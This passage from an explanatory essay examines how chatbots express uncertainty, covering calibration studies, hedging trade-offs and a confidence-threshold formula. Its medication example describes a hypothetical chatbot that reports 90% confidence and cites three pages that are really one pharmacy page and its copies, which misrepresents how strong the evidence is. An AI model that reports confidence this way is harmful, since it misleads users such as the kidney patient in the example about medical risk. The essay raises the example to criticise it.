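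Sentences can therefore express a probability, but with some loss of accuracy. Averaged over the three sets, the corrected figures had an ECE of 0.06, and the sentences based on them had an ECE of 0.15. The wording was also only a weak guide to which answers were right (AUROC 0.59 to 0.66), mostly because the agreement between the models' answers was itself a weak guide.

The readers in this study were the same three small models that had rated the phrases. Their ratings correlated at about 0.85 with people's on an earlier benchmark, but the models' instructions included examples of human ratings from that benchmark, so the true correlation may be lower. Yeh and colleagues did not test whether people make better decisions after reading the calibrated wording.

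### A medication question answered from one page

Suppose someone with kidney disease asks a chatbot whether a painkiller is safe to take with their blood pressure tablets. The chatbot finds a pharmacy's web page that says the combination is fine for healthy adults, and two health sites that copied its text. It replies that the combination is safe, states 90% confidence and cites all three pages.

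A short note would be more useful to this reader than the figure and the three citations, which leave out what matters most: "This answer is based on one pharmacy page about healthy adults. Two other sites repeat that page. None of the three mentions kidney disease."

The reader can see from the number of independent sources, here one, that nothing else has confirmed the advice, though the advice may still be right. A single page from a medicines regulator could be better evidence than several independent blogs, so the reader also needs to know who published each source. The system may also miscount, since software often fails to recognize that two articles share a source.

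Disagreement between pages would be a useful warning. If another page advised against the combination, the reader could look for a reason, such as a different dose or a more recent warning. The disagreement would not show which page is right, and a single poorly checked website could cause it. The absence of disagreement means little in this case, because the sources are one page and its copies.

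The gap matters most to this reader because the pharmacy page may be entirely correct about healthy adults and still not apply to someone with kidney disease. People often fail to notice missing information, and the participants who caught ChatGPT's mistakes mostly did so by spotting contradictions, which a gap doesn't create. But the gap shows only that the page doesn't establish whether the painkiller is dangerous for this person. The chatbot can report the gap only if it has information about the kidney disease and identifies it as potentially relevant.

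With this note, the reader has a specific question to ask a pharmacist. The note is a proposal based on evidence about sources and missing information, but none of these studies tested a note like it.

### When hedging makes people ignore good answers

Adding more warnings can also do harm. Li and Aral found that marking uncertain parts of an answer in orange reduced trust, including for questions about healthcare and vaccines. Trust fell less when the answer also had green marks for high confidence. No group saw only green marks, although the abstract says that highlighting reduces trust whether confidence is high or low. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain text made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

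The experiment by Si and colleagues shows roughly how large this trade-off is. Showing arguments for both sides is a strong form of hedging, since the reader gets no verdict. It raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right. If ChatGPT is right on 78 of 100 claims, people shown both sides would judge about 5 more claims correctly where it is wrong and 11 fewer where it is right. Their total would be about 69 correct judgments, compared with 76 for people shown the plain explanation.

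If the system could show both sides only when its verdict was wrong, people would judge about 80 correctly. Hedging is therefore most useful when the system hedges only the answers that are likely to be wrong, instead of putting a warning on every answer. To do this, the system needs confidence estimates that distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

At the rates in this experiment, showing both sides improves people's accuracy only when the verdict has less than a 60% chance of being right. That threshold treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer does r times as much harm as rejecting a right one, hedging is worthwhile when the chance p that the answer is right satisfies:

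$$p < \frac{0.21\,r}{0.21\,r + 0.14}$$

The confidence threshold for giving a plain answer depends on the 21-point gain from hedging wrong verdicts and the 14-point loss from hedging right ones. If taking a dangerous painkiller is five times as bad as needlessly avoiding a safe one, the threshold rises to 88%. A chatbot that reports 90% confidence would give the plain answer, but if only 70% of its answers at that confidence are right, it should hedge.
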